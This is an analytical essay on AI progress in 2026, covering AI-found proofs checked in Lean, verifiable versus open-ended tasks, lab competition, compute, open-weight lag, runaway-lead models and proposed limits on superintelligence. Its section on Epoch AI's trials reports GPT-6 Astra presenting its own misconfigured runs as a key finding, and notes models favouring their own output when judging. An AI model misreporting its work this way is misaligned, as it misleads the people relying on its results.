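Alpöge guided Claude for months. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises a Quanta article that describes repeated rounds of expert direction. But Mowshowitz quotes Alpöge as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

There was no paper to read. Alpöge released 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, and explained that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof a day later, after four checks:

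1. The formal statement means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. Experts had already vetted the version in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics.
2. The code compiles without errors, as dozens of people confirmed on their own computers.
3. The theorem that the code proves is exactly Mathlib's statement. Two independent tools compared them.
4. The logic is valid. Several proof checkers, some by outside programmers and in different programming languages, accepted it.

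*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes a separate check at the University of Waterloo. All 175,187 files compiled, and a second proof checker found no errors in the 1,484,729 declarations on which the main theorems depend.

Only the first of the four checks needs mathematical judgement, because a computer can't tell whether a formal statement captures what people care about. Mathematicians had settled that question long before Claude started.

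Finding the matrix exponent took less human guidance, as far as is publicly known. OpenAI published the faster method in October, and outside researchers have since proved again that it works. On 24 November the company released an AI-generated proof that nothing faster is possible. Andreas Maier's article *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026) reports that Lean has checked the exponent. OpenAI has found many results with hardly any human direction. According to Torres, most of the 377 results it released in October came from a single prompt.

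### Why mathematics and code suit AI

A task is verifiable if a computer can quickly check the result. Proofs in Lean are the clearest case, and programs with good tests come close. Verifiability helps AI both in training and in use.

To train a model, reinforcement learning (RL) needs a reliable way to tell which answers are correct. A checker is also useful after training, because it lets the model make many attempts and keep one that passes. If a model has a 1 percent chance of proving a theorem on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one valid proof in 500 attempts is 1 − 0.99^500, or 99.3 percent, and the proof checker Lean will identify it.

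Now suppose the model writes 500 research plans, again with a 1 percent chance that each is good, and a reviewer approves all the good ones but also 5 percent of the bad ones. The reviewer will approve about 5 good plans and 25 bad ones, so five-sixths of the approved plans will be bad, even though the reviewer is right about 95 percent of the time. Using those approvals as rewards in RL would mostly teach the model to write plans that look good.

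Progress is uneven even among tasks that can be checked automatically. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* splits Epoch AI's capability index by subject. GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. Automatic checking makes fast progress possible, but companies still have to train their models for a particular subject.

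### Patel's argument from mathematics to AI research

Patel expects AI research to go the same way as mathematics, where models improved quickly. In 2023, models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2024 they could solve almost none of the problems from a high-school competition. In 2025 they won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In autumn 2026 an OpenAI model solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. It was one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars each.

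Patel attributes this to persistence and a superhuman ability to connect ideas from neighbouring fields. Toby Ord, the Oxford researcher who studied the returns to RL, objects that proving things is only part of mathematics. He sees very little evidence that AI can come up with powerful questions or open up new fields. Patel accepts that progress has been uneven, but replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without those abilities.

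Patel then argues that AI research needs those abilities less than mathematics does. Mathematicians want to understand, so inventing group theory was worth far more than settling any one conjecture. AI companies mostly want to know what works, and deep learning has advanced for fifteen years without much new theory. Many researchers had identified attention, the transformer's central mechanism, as useful for handling long texts before the transformer appeared in 2017. Patel concludes that AI could match the best human AI researchers within a few years by searching through known ideas as persistently as it now does in mathematics.

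The Riemann proof supports the step about understanding. Rubinstein is writing a guide to it with the help of three AI systems, but the draft of 22 November ran to 265 pages and still relied on thirteen unproved hypotheses. Many mathematicians are disappointed to have a correct proof that hardly anyone can follow, whereas an AI company would be delighted to have a way to halve its training costs, even if it were just as hard to understand.

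AI may also be more inventive than Patel's argument requires. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for years, said OpenAI's proof contains a completely new construction. But people had posed all five questions, most of them decades earlier, so the results are little evidence of whether AI can choose good questions.

### Which parts of AI research can a computer check?

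The analogy is weaker for checking results. Dozens of people could compile the Riemann proof within a day. Checking a new training method at full scale requires training a frontier model, which takes a company months and a large share of its computers. The table gives rough times for some typical parts of the job.

| Part of AI research | How to check the result | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Making training code faster | Time it and compare the trained models | Minutes to hours |
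| Improving how a small model learns | Measure how well it predicts new text | Hours to days |
| Showing that a method works at frontier scale | Train a very large model | Weeks to months |
| Designing a test of what AI can do | Ask experts, then see whether the test proves informative | Days to months |
| Choosing a research direction | Wait for the results | Months to years |

Experiments also differ from proofs in that a useless idea can pass by luck. If an AI tries 1,000 useless changes to a small model and 5 percent pass the test by chance, 50 will seem to work. Repeating the test on those 50 leaves two or three, and a third round will usually remove them. The repeats add only about 50 runs to the original 1,000.

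Repeating small experiments can't show whether a method works on large models, though. Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer's advantage over the older LSTM grew with the size of the training run, so a search that used only tiny models would have undervalued one of the field's most important ideas. Patel's argument is therefore strongest for faster code and for methods whose benefits show up at small scale.

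METR's tests of Anthropic's models show a similar divide. In September, METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 to be a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, based mainly on its performance in a version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a competition to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. But METR still thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development.

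In an earlier test, in June, METR (2026) gave 38 of its hardest software tasks to Claude Mythos 5, which solved some that no public model had solved before. But on a more open-ended research task, the model made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. The speedrun doesn't test this kind of judgement, because its organisers have already decided what to measure.

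The more open-ended work a job involves, the more this limits progress, because the work that still needs people caps the overall speed-up (Amdahl's law).

### How well do models do on open-ended work?

In November, Kinniment and colleagues at METR added tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers scored. METR's employees considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

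According to the same summary, METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations. That seems to conflict with the finding that none was useful. Faisal suggests that the designs were promising but not good enough for METR to use. If so, models went from "clearly below the bar" to nearly useful within a year, which is considerable progress on a task that no program can score.

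A trend would be more informative than two verdicts, but METR has only a few such tasks, and its researcher Matt Putz expects trends on them to stay hard to establish. An expert has to read every attempt, and experts can disagree. In November, OpenAI similarly reported that its models did worse on tasks from its employees than on the more easily verified tasks in METR's original suite.

Epoch AI has the most detailed evidence from ordinary office work. Its staff gave models some of their own regular tasks, such as planning research and designing graphics, and graded the results by the standards they apply to one another. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the requirements on average. But Epoch AI would have rejected or sent back every piece of their work if an employee had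 submitted it.

GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but set their output limit too low, so 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about what the models could do. An automatic check might have missed the mistake because the code had run. AI systems that build on one another's research would need to catch such mistakes to keep them from distorting later work.

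The October scores exclude a basic chart-making task, which Hong and colleagues removed because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch AI now partly automates that step. If it keeps removing the easiest tasks as models improve, average scores will understate progress.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) repeated the exercise in November with six models. None met the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent, though they score about the same on Epoch AI's capability index. General benchmark scores are evidently of little use for predicting which of two leading models will do better at this work.

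If the two rounds are comparable, Anthropic's best score rose by 17 points between models released about two months apart, while OpenAI's didn't change. This suggests that models can improve quickly at open-ended work too, at least at one company. The remaining weaknesses were mostly in research, where models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings.

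They also preferred their own output to better work by people. This is a problem for having one AI judge another, the obvious substitute for an automatic checker. It is also a reason for caution about Anthropic's finding that Claude's suggested next steps in research often beat the researcher's, since the judge was another copy of Claude.

### A growing gap, and slow institutions

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to transform society and its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they see a "growing chasm" between verifiable and open-ended tasks, and note that most tests of progress towards recursive self-improvement use verifiable ones. They are therefore running their own evaluations on long, messy tasks. In the first results, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected research papers written by frontier AI agents.

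There is good evidence for a gap, but less for the claim that it is growing. Naam's comparison of METR's chart with company data supports the claim, since by Faisal's account the difference roughly tripled between June and November. The improvements on METR's evaluation task and in Epoch AI's second round are evidence against it. Nobody has a common scale for the two kinds of work either, so comparing a model's longest software task in hours with a reviewer's opinion of its paper can't show which ability is growing faster.

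The other half of their case is that new AI abilities take time to affect the economy and society. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing AI methods, building products with them and getting people to adopt those products. Each step can only happen so fast, so they expected the largest economic and social effects to take decades. The 2026 essay still argues that people and organisations will set the pace. For example, AI may find new drugs quickly, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and safety risks.

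Kapoor and colleagues ask whether such obstacles could be reduced, for example by replacing part of a trial with computer simulations or by changing how regulators work. They criticise people who would protect existing institutions for their own sake. They also want society to become better at withstanding harm from AI, because they expect highly capable models to remain widely available whatever developers do to align their own models.

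This argument is about AI's effects on society, so it doesn't directly contradict Patel. AI research happens inside a few companies that can change their methods without waiting for a regulator, so it could speed up greatly even if hospitals and courts change slowly. But organisational limits may slow AI companies too, as Anthropic's staff already struggle to read everything their agents produce.

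Mathematics has few of the obstacles that slow medicine, but people still take time to absorb what AI has done in mathematics. Checking the Riemann proof took a day, but Aaronson expects that extracting its ideas will take years.

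## Do a few companies drive the progress?

A few companies lead AI progress, but none has stayed far ahead for long. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the only companies to have held the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) since March 2023, and competing with them costs billions of dollars a year. Yet the best models that anyone can download are only about three or four months behind. If AI takes over AI research, even a small lead might grow quickly.

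### Who has led, and by how much

GPT-4 took the lead in Epoch AI's scores on 14 March 2023. In the 1,267 days from then until 1 September 2026, an OpenAI model led for 1,020 days, an Anthropic model for 208 and a Google model for 39. GPT-4 led for almost a year, about a third of OpenAI's total. Since then the lead has changed hands nine times.

The leads are often too small to mean much. In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 beat GPT-5.5 Pro's record by 0.8 points, which is well within the margin of error and equals about three weeks of progress at the trend rate of 14 points a year. The table converts each company's gap into months at the same rate.

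| Company | Best model by 1 September 2026 | ECI score | Months behind the top score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | – |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 0.7 |
| Moonshot (China) | Kimi K3 | 157.3 | 4.4 |
| Google | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 157.1 | 4.6 |
| Alibaba (China) | Qwen 3.8 Max | 156.4 | 5.2 |
| xAI | Grok 4.6 | 156.2 | 5.4 |
| DeepSeek (China) | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 155.2 | 6.3 |
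| Meta | Muse Spark 1.2 | 155.2 | 6.3 |

Google's entry comes from its Flash line of smaller, cheaper models, so the table may understate what the company can build.

The race looks even closer when people vote. On the Arena, a public website, visitors compare two anonymous answers and pick the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings like those of chess players. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives the ratings for March 2026 as 1,503 for Anthropic, 1,495 for xAI, 1,494 for Google and 1,481 for OpenAI. In the standard Elo formula, a model rated d points above another should win this share of their contests:

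win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

The 22-point gap between Anthropic and OpenAI corresponds to a win rate of 53 percent for the higher-rated model. OpenAI's 205-point lead over Google in early 2023 corresponds to 76 percent. Stanford HAI also expresses gaps as percentages of the ratings, such as 2.7 percent between the best American and Chinese models, but these percentages mean little because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. That 2.7 percent gap is 39 points, which corresponds to a win rate of 56 percent.

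Arena votes are a poor guide to which company leads on hard problems. Many everyday questions are easy for every leading model, which pushes win rates towards one half. A company can also tune its models to please the Arena's voters. In March 2026 OpenAI ranked last of the four companies by votes, but its GPT-5.4 Pro ranked first on the ECI. It scored 6.5 points above xAI's best model, a gap equal to more than five months of progress.

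### The leaders' computers and training costs

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute the five largest American developers were using at the end of 2025 for research, training and serving customers. It measures compute by the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would supply the same processing power. The last column of the table assumes that the world had the equivalent of 16 million H100s in operation.

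| Developer | H100 equivalents | 90 percent range | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11 percent |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10 percent |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7 percent |
| Meta's AI laboratory | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6 percent |
| SpaceXAI, formerly xAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4 percent |

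The five developers together used about 38 percent of the world's AI compute. The world total is uncertain because nobody knows how long it takes to put new chips into use. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gives a total of 16 million if the delay is three months and 12 million if it is six. The lower total would raise the five developers' share to about half. Other companies use the rest for things like recommending posts and advertisements, generating video and running less advanced language models.

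Ownership of AI compute is more concentrated than its use. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's total at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their compute, sometimes from competitors. Anthropic rents chips from Google, and in 2026 it agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for xAI's entire Colossus 1 data centre and part of a second one.

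More compute has not guaranteed the lead. Anthropic reportedly spent just over 40 percent as much as OpenAI on cloud computing in both 2024 and 2025, but took the ECI record in June 2026. Google DeepMind probably had about as much compute as OpenAI and held the record for only 39 days.

The two leaders, OpenAI and Anthropic, could still quickly increase their share of the world's compute. If they start with 20 percent and quadruple their supply every year while the world total triples, they will have about 80 percent within five years. After that, their supply could grow only as fast as the total.

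Developers rarely publish the cost of a training run. In 2024, Ben Cottier and colleagues estimated that the cost of the largest runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016 and would pass $1 billion by 2027. A rough estimate for Claude Mythos Preview is $1.4 billion, based on Greenblatt's guess that its training took 10²⁷ calculations. If an H100 chip does about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, the run needed about 700 million chip-hours. The estimate assumes $2 per chip-hour, roughly the price implied by OpenAI's spending in 2025.

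Staying at the frontier costs far more than a single training run, because companies also pay for experiments and for serving their users. OpenAI expected to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as the year before. In 2025, it used about half of its compute for research and development, including training, and the other half to run its products.

### How far behind are open-weight and Chinese models?

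An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone may download and run. The strongest is Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag by finding the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as high as the open-weight one. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi's level 64 days before Moonshot released Kimi's weights on 4 November. By 3 December the lag was 93 days, because 29 more days had passed without a better open-weight model.

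Lags measured on release day are therefore shorter than the usual gap. If open-weight developers release a model every four months, and each one matches a closed model that is two months old, their lag will grow from two months to six between releases and average four.

Epoch AI also puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. The average gap in score was 8 ECI points, or nearly seven months of progress at the trend rate, so the lag looks longer when measured by score than by date. Epoch AI's earlier estimate was three months and 7 points. A Mozilla report covered in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* gives a four-month lag for Chinese open-weight models.

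Public benchmarks may understate how far followers trail the leaders, because developers can train on the questions or on similar ones. *How far behind are open models?*, a comparison on 17 benchmarks, found that open models lagged by four to six months on public tests but by eight to ten months on tests with private questions.

The companies with closed models can also widen their lead again quickly. At its launch in October, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, with 58. By early December, Kimi was 11 to 12 points behind the best closed models on that index (EconoTimes, 2026, *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level*).

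Open-weight models and Chinese models overlap heavily, but they are not the same group. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind on 3 December, almost twice as far behind as Kimi. Some of the strongest Chinese models are closed.

### Models that companies keep to themselves

All these comparisons use released models. Raschka notes that the leading companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private, and no outsider has regularly measured how much earlier. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, and announced o3 about four months before its release. At today's trend rate, a head start of four to seven months would amount to 5 to 8 ECI points.

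The best-known restricted model, Claude Mythos Preview, was ahead only briefly. Anthropic gave access only to selected organisations. Sixteen days after the announcement, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored about as high on the ECI. Anthropic had Mythos Preview before announcing it, so its head start was longer than 16 days.

A hidden lead matters most if the model is useful for AI research. Its developer can then use it to build the next model before competitors have anything as good.

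### How rivals catch up

Repeating a discovery is easier than making it. OpenAI released its first reasoning models on 12 September 2024 but kept the details of their training secret and hid their full reasoning from users. DeepSeek's R1 followed 130 days later, with a higher ECI score than either of them. DeepSeek also published a description of its training method, so other developers could copy it without working it out themselves.

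People also carry knowledge between companies. In 2025 Meta offered very large pay packages to recruit researchers. Llama 4 Maverick, which Meta released that April, was 11.6 ECI points behind the best model then available. A year later, Meta's Muse Spark was 6 points behind. Hiring can't explain all of the improvement, because Meta also moved a great deal of compute to frontier AI.

Thinking Machines is a newer example. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, founded it in early 2025, and John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, is its chief scientist. It released its first models in July 2026, and the better one scored 150.2, a level OpenAI had passed nine months earlier.

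A third route is distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another. The new model learns to imitate good answers, so its developer doesn't have to work out how to produce them. Thinking Machines reportedly trained its first models partly on outputs from an older Kimi model. Distillation works best for catching up, since it needs a stronger model to copy.

Secrecy slows the spread of methods. Anthropic's redactions in METR's assessment suggest that it thinks competitors could use its methods. Closed companies also have feedback from their own users, an advantage that papers and new employees can't transfer. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that they could pull ahead by using this feedback for reinforcement learning. Developers who only publish a model's weights see little of what people do with it. Interconnects expects open models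 to remain in "perpetual catch-up", because the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible.

### Yudkowsky, Hanson and the runaway project

In 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson debated on the blog *Overcoming Bias* whether one AI project could get far ahead of the rest of the world. Yudkowsky, a co-founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought it could. He argued that human and chimpanzee brains are fairly similar in design, yet only humans have built cities and computers, so a few insights might separate a weak AI from an extremely powerful one.

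Yudkowsky compared self-improving AI to a nuclear pile, where a chain reaction dies out below a critical point and keeps growing just above it. The first project to pass that point might go from unimpressive to far beyond human ability within weeks or even hours, too fast for a competitor a few months behind to catch up.

Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, replied that innovation rarely works like this. Most progress comes from many small improvements, which others copy or buy. Farming and industry both made the world economy grow much faster, but no small group kept the gains. To pull away, one project would have to improve faster than everyone else combined, without their help. Hanson also thought that a capable AI would need more knowledge than one small team could put together.

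Yudkowsky and Hanson returned to the question in 2017, after DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go without studying human games and beat the company's earlier programs. Yudkowsky took this as evidence that a simple design could improve very quickly without accumulated human knowledge. Hanson answered that success at one board game is little evidence of how hard general intelligence is to build.

Language models have supported parts of both Yudkowsky's and Hanson's arguments. One general design, the transformer, works for a wide range of tasks, as Yudkowsky's view would suggest. The models need vast knowledge, as Hanson thought, but a single company could collect much of it from the web. Hanson has been right about competition so far, as large companies spend billions and reach similar results within months of each other. But Yudkowsky's main prediction was about AI that does its own research,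 which nobody has built yet.

### Would a small lead grow?

One way to test this is with the equation for the software feedback loop, where r is the return to research. Suppose two companies have equal compute and learn nothing from each other. The first fully automates its research 90 days before the second, and each takes 30 days to double its software level the first time. The table shows the leader's software level divided by the follower's.

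| r | Day 90, when the follower starts | Day 120 | Day 365 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 5.3 times | 3.8 times | 1.7 times |
| 1 | 8 times | 8 times | 8 times |
| 1.5 | 18 times | 94 times | The equation breaks down on day 145 |

The follower reaches every level exactly 90 days after the leader, whatever r is. If r is below 1, the leader makes less and less progress in 90 days, so its lead fades. If r is above 1, the lead soon becomes enormous. A lead of 94 times means the leader's AI can do 94 times as much research on the same computers, though it might not be nearly that far ahead at other work.

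Copying would shrink the lead but might not remove it. If the follower could copy every advance after 60 days, the leader's advantage on day 120 with r at 1.5 would fall from 94 times to 38 times. An outsider that copies after three months, about Kimi's current lag, would gain nothing in this example, because the follower is only 90 days behind even without copying.

Compute could matter more. If the follower had twice as many computers and could do twice as much research with them, it would complete ten doublings on day 156, only 25 days after the leader. OpenAI had about 1.5 times as much compute as Anthropic at the end of 2025. A company that splits its compute evenly between research and customers could also double its research compute by turning away all its customers, though it would lose the revenue that pays for the computers.

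Today's loop seems to be well below the point where leads would grow by themselves. The lead on the ECI changes often, which fits that estimate but doesn't show what would happen once AI did all the research.

### Could the leading companies agree on limits?

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed that AI companies agree on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they argue that keeping people in control is a reason both to continue building AI and to limit it. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) explains that companies would have to show that their safeguards work before each increase in capability.

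Altman and Brockman want limits even on AI that shares human goals, because something "vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). They would rather never build superintelligence than give up that control, and they think every frontier company should be willing to make the same commitment. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve.

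OpenAI's chief scientist had put forward a version earlier in November in which each company would individually adopt the common limits and promise not to cross one until it could understand and monitor its AI well enough. Kaplan, of Anthropic, doubts that perplexity is a suitable yardstick but is "eager to collaborate" on shared measures. In September, OpenAI had already said that it was creating a standards body with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The companies were considering a model from American finance, where an industry-run regulator oversees brokers.

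Such an agreement works only if the companies that drive progress sign it. If the leaders stopped at a limit and everyone else kept going at the same speed, a company four months behind would reach the limit four months later. It might take longer, because followers depend partly on the leaders' papers, staff and outputs. If they progressed only half as fast without new work to copy, it would take eight months. But if an outsider automated its research during the pause and r was above 1, it could overtake the companies that had stopped.

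OpenAI wrote in September that risky capabilities "will not remain confined to a few frontier laboratories". Limits agreed by three or four companies could therefore delay those capabilities by months, but a longer pause would require Moonshot, Alibaba, DeepSeek and others to take part or lose access to the compute they need.

Even the leading companies have strong reasons not to stop first. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Anthropic, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They said that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to deliberately slow frontier AI development as a whole. They asked the American government to support an international effort to build those tools.

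## Do national programmes drive the progress?

So far, national programmes have driven little of the progress directly. Private companies build all the leading models and pay for most of the computers. Governments have more influence over the conditions those companies work in. The United States and China both pay for research, supply land, power and chips, and restrict their rivals, but neither has publicly started its own project to build AGI.

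### Public and private money

Public research money mattered most before AI was profitable. In 2004, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, which the Canadian government partly funds, began backing a neural-network programme led by Geoffrey Hinton, when few others were interested. In 2012, Hinton and two students built AlexNet, which helped start the current boom.

Private spending is now far larger than government spending. The first figure in the table, Stanford HAI's count of twelve years of American government contracts and grants, is a fourteenth of what private investors put into American AI in 2025 alone. The figures for the Genesis Mission, a federal programme to use AI in science, come from Wilkinson (2026), *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*, and those for the four companies come from Fitzgerald (2026), *Follow the CAPEX*.

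| Spending in the United States | Period | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Government contracts and grants for AI | 2013–2024 | $20.4 billion |
| Federal agencies' commitments to the Genesis Mission | First year | More than $5 billion |
| Senate committee's draft limit for the mission at the Department of Energy | Fiscal year 2027 | About $468 million |
| Private investment in AI | 2025 | $285.9 billion |
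| Capital spending by Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft | 2026, expected | $720–740 billion |

In the third quarter of 2026, the four companies spent more than $210 billion, or about $95 million an hour. At that rate, they would spend the Senate committee's whole amount in five hours. Some of their money goes on buildings and equipment unrelated to AI, and some public spending on AI doesn't pass through contracts and grants, but neither is nearly large enough to close the gap.

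### The Genesis Mission

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) advises Congress on relations with China. The top recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI first. The original Manhattan Project built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. The USCC wanted multi-year contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also wanted AI equipment to have a "DX" rating, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders before others. Even under this plan, private companies would have done much of the work.

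A year later, President Trump signed the order *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025). It compares the mission to the Manhattan Project "in urgency and ambition", but the aim is to use AI for scientific discovery, and the order never mentions AGI. It directs the Department of Energy to build a platform that gives scientists computers, data and AI agents. The order provided no money, so funding depends on Congress.

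The Genesis Mission's first-year results are mostly inputs. According to the Department of Energy's *The Energy Department is Delivering on President Trump's Genesis Mission* (2026), the mission has started 297 research projects across 369 institutions and brought the Lux supercomputer into service in less than a year. One project aims to simulate up to a billion scenarios for the electric grid in 24 hours. The mission's goal is to double the productivity and impact of American science within a decade, which would require growth of about 7 percent a year.

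Funding is already a problem for the mission. Both chambers of Congress rejected a White House request for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office. Darío Gil, who directs the mission, told Wilkinson that "we are limited by funding". Zhang (2026) writes in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* that Gil also disputes reports that his office is diverting other research money to the mission.

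The Genesis Mission differs most clearly from the Manhattan Project in who supplies the technology. In the 1940s the government owned the bomb and the factories that made its materials, whereas companies have now promised the government $2.5 billion in computing, access to models and other help. The mission may speed up science a good deal, but it mainly uses frontier AI that companies have already built.

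### Land, power and chips

Stargate, the best-known American data-centre project, is a private venture, though people sometimes mistake it for a government programme. OpenAI and its partners announced it at the White House in January 2025 and planned to spend $500 billion of private money. Eighteen months later, according to ServerNews' *Stargate* (2026), the project faced many risks, and its organisers had yet to prove that they could turn the plan into working data centres.

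Construction has continued, though. Builders broke ground in June on a $16 billion campus for OpenAI and Oracle (Obando, 2026, *Walbridge breaks ground on $16B Stargate data center*). Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* projects that another site will hold the equivalent of 5.1 million H100 chips in late 2028. That is almost three times the computing power OpenAI used in total at the end of 2025.

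Governments can help such projects with things that money alone can't quickly buy. In July 2025 the Department of Energy chose four of its sites, including Oak Ridge and Savannah River, for private data centres and power plants. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 had already set aside $39 billion to subsidise chip factories in the United States. Both measures could speed up AI, especially if a shortage of electricity or local opposition holds companies back. But nobody has shown how much sooner any frontier model arrived because of them.

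State-backed computers don't guarantee good models either. Stanford HAI counts 41 publicly owned or part-public AI supercomputers in North America and 44 in Europe and Central Asia, up from 3 there in 2018. Yet the leading models on the Epoch Capabilities Index are all American or Chinese. The count doesn't account for the size of each machine, and Europe's public spending has been modest. Britain, the largest spender, committed $1.6 billion in contracts between 2013 and 2024.

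Some "national" infrastructure is also largely private. OpenAI has extended Stargate through partnerships with the United Arab Emirates, Britain, South Korea, India and other countries. These countries get computers within their borders, but the frontier models still come from an American company.

### China's programme

China's government plays a larger part in AI than America's, though mostly in chips and adoption. In August 2025 the State Council issued its "AI Plus" plan to spread AI through the economy. The plan sets a target of 70 percent adoption of new smart devices and AI agents by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030, but no target date for AGI.

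The chip programme is more directly relevant to frontier models. In May 2024 China set up the third phase of its national chip fund with 344 billion yuan, about $48 billion, to reduce its dependence on foreign technology. A separate AI fund of 60 billion yuan followed in early 2025. These are large sums for public programmes, but the chip fund's total is less than 25% of what the four American companies spent in one quarter of 2026. China also had 85 state-backed AI supercomputers by 2025, about twice as many as North America.

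China's best models nevertheless come from companies such as Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek, a hedge fund spin-off. Big Chinese companies also pay for their own data centres. Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* cites a forecast that Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance, Baidu and five American companies will together spend $957 billion in 2026. State support may have helped the Chinese companies get chips, power and trained engineers, but the models are not products of a state project.

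### Restricting rivals

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022 to limit the compute available to Chinese developers. It has both tightened and loosened the rules since then. If the compute used for the best models grows fourfold a year, a country with equally good methods but half its rival's compute is six months behind, and one with a quarter is a year behind.

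The chip restrictions do seem to hurt Chinese developers. In 2024 DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. But the best Chinese models are only about four to six months behind the American ones. Better methods, copying and smuggled chips could all have kept the gap small. The USCC's *Comprehensive List of the Commission’s 2025 Recommendations* (2025) proposes a single government body to deal with China's "systematic and persistent evasion" of export controls and sanctions.

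The controls may have worked even if the gap is small, since without them there might be no gap. But they could backfire over time, because they give Chinese companies a reason to buy Chinese chips and the state a reason to pay for better ones.

On 16 October 2026 China proposed its own export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) explains that the draft would cover running restricted models on computers abroad, but not using them through a website or app. New open-source releases would get simpler licensing. Technology that is already public would be exempt, so the rules would do little to cut off the open-weight models that foreigners already use. Even before China adopts a final list, exporters must register the listed technologies in advance, according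 to ChinaTalk.

Export controls can also hold back a country's own companies, as the American directive on Claude Fable 5 did in June 2026.

### Will the state take over?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in the 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that the American government would start some kind of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He argued that AI would soon automate AI research and quickly become superintelligent. Superintelligence would give whoever had it a decisive military advantage, so foreign spies would do everything they could to steal it, and a start-up couldn't defend itself against a major intelligence service. Once officials understood this, he argued, they would not leave such a weapon to a private company.

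This would not require formal nationalisation. Aschenbrenner thought that AI developers, cloud companies and the government might form a joint venture, much as defence contractors work closely with the Pentagon today.

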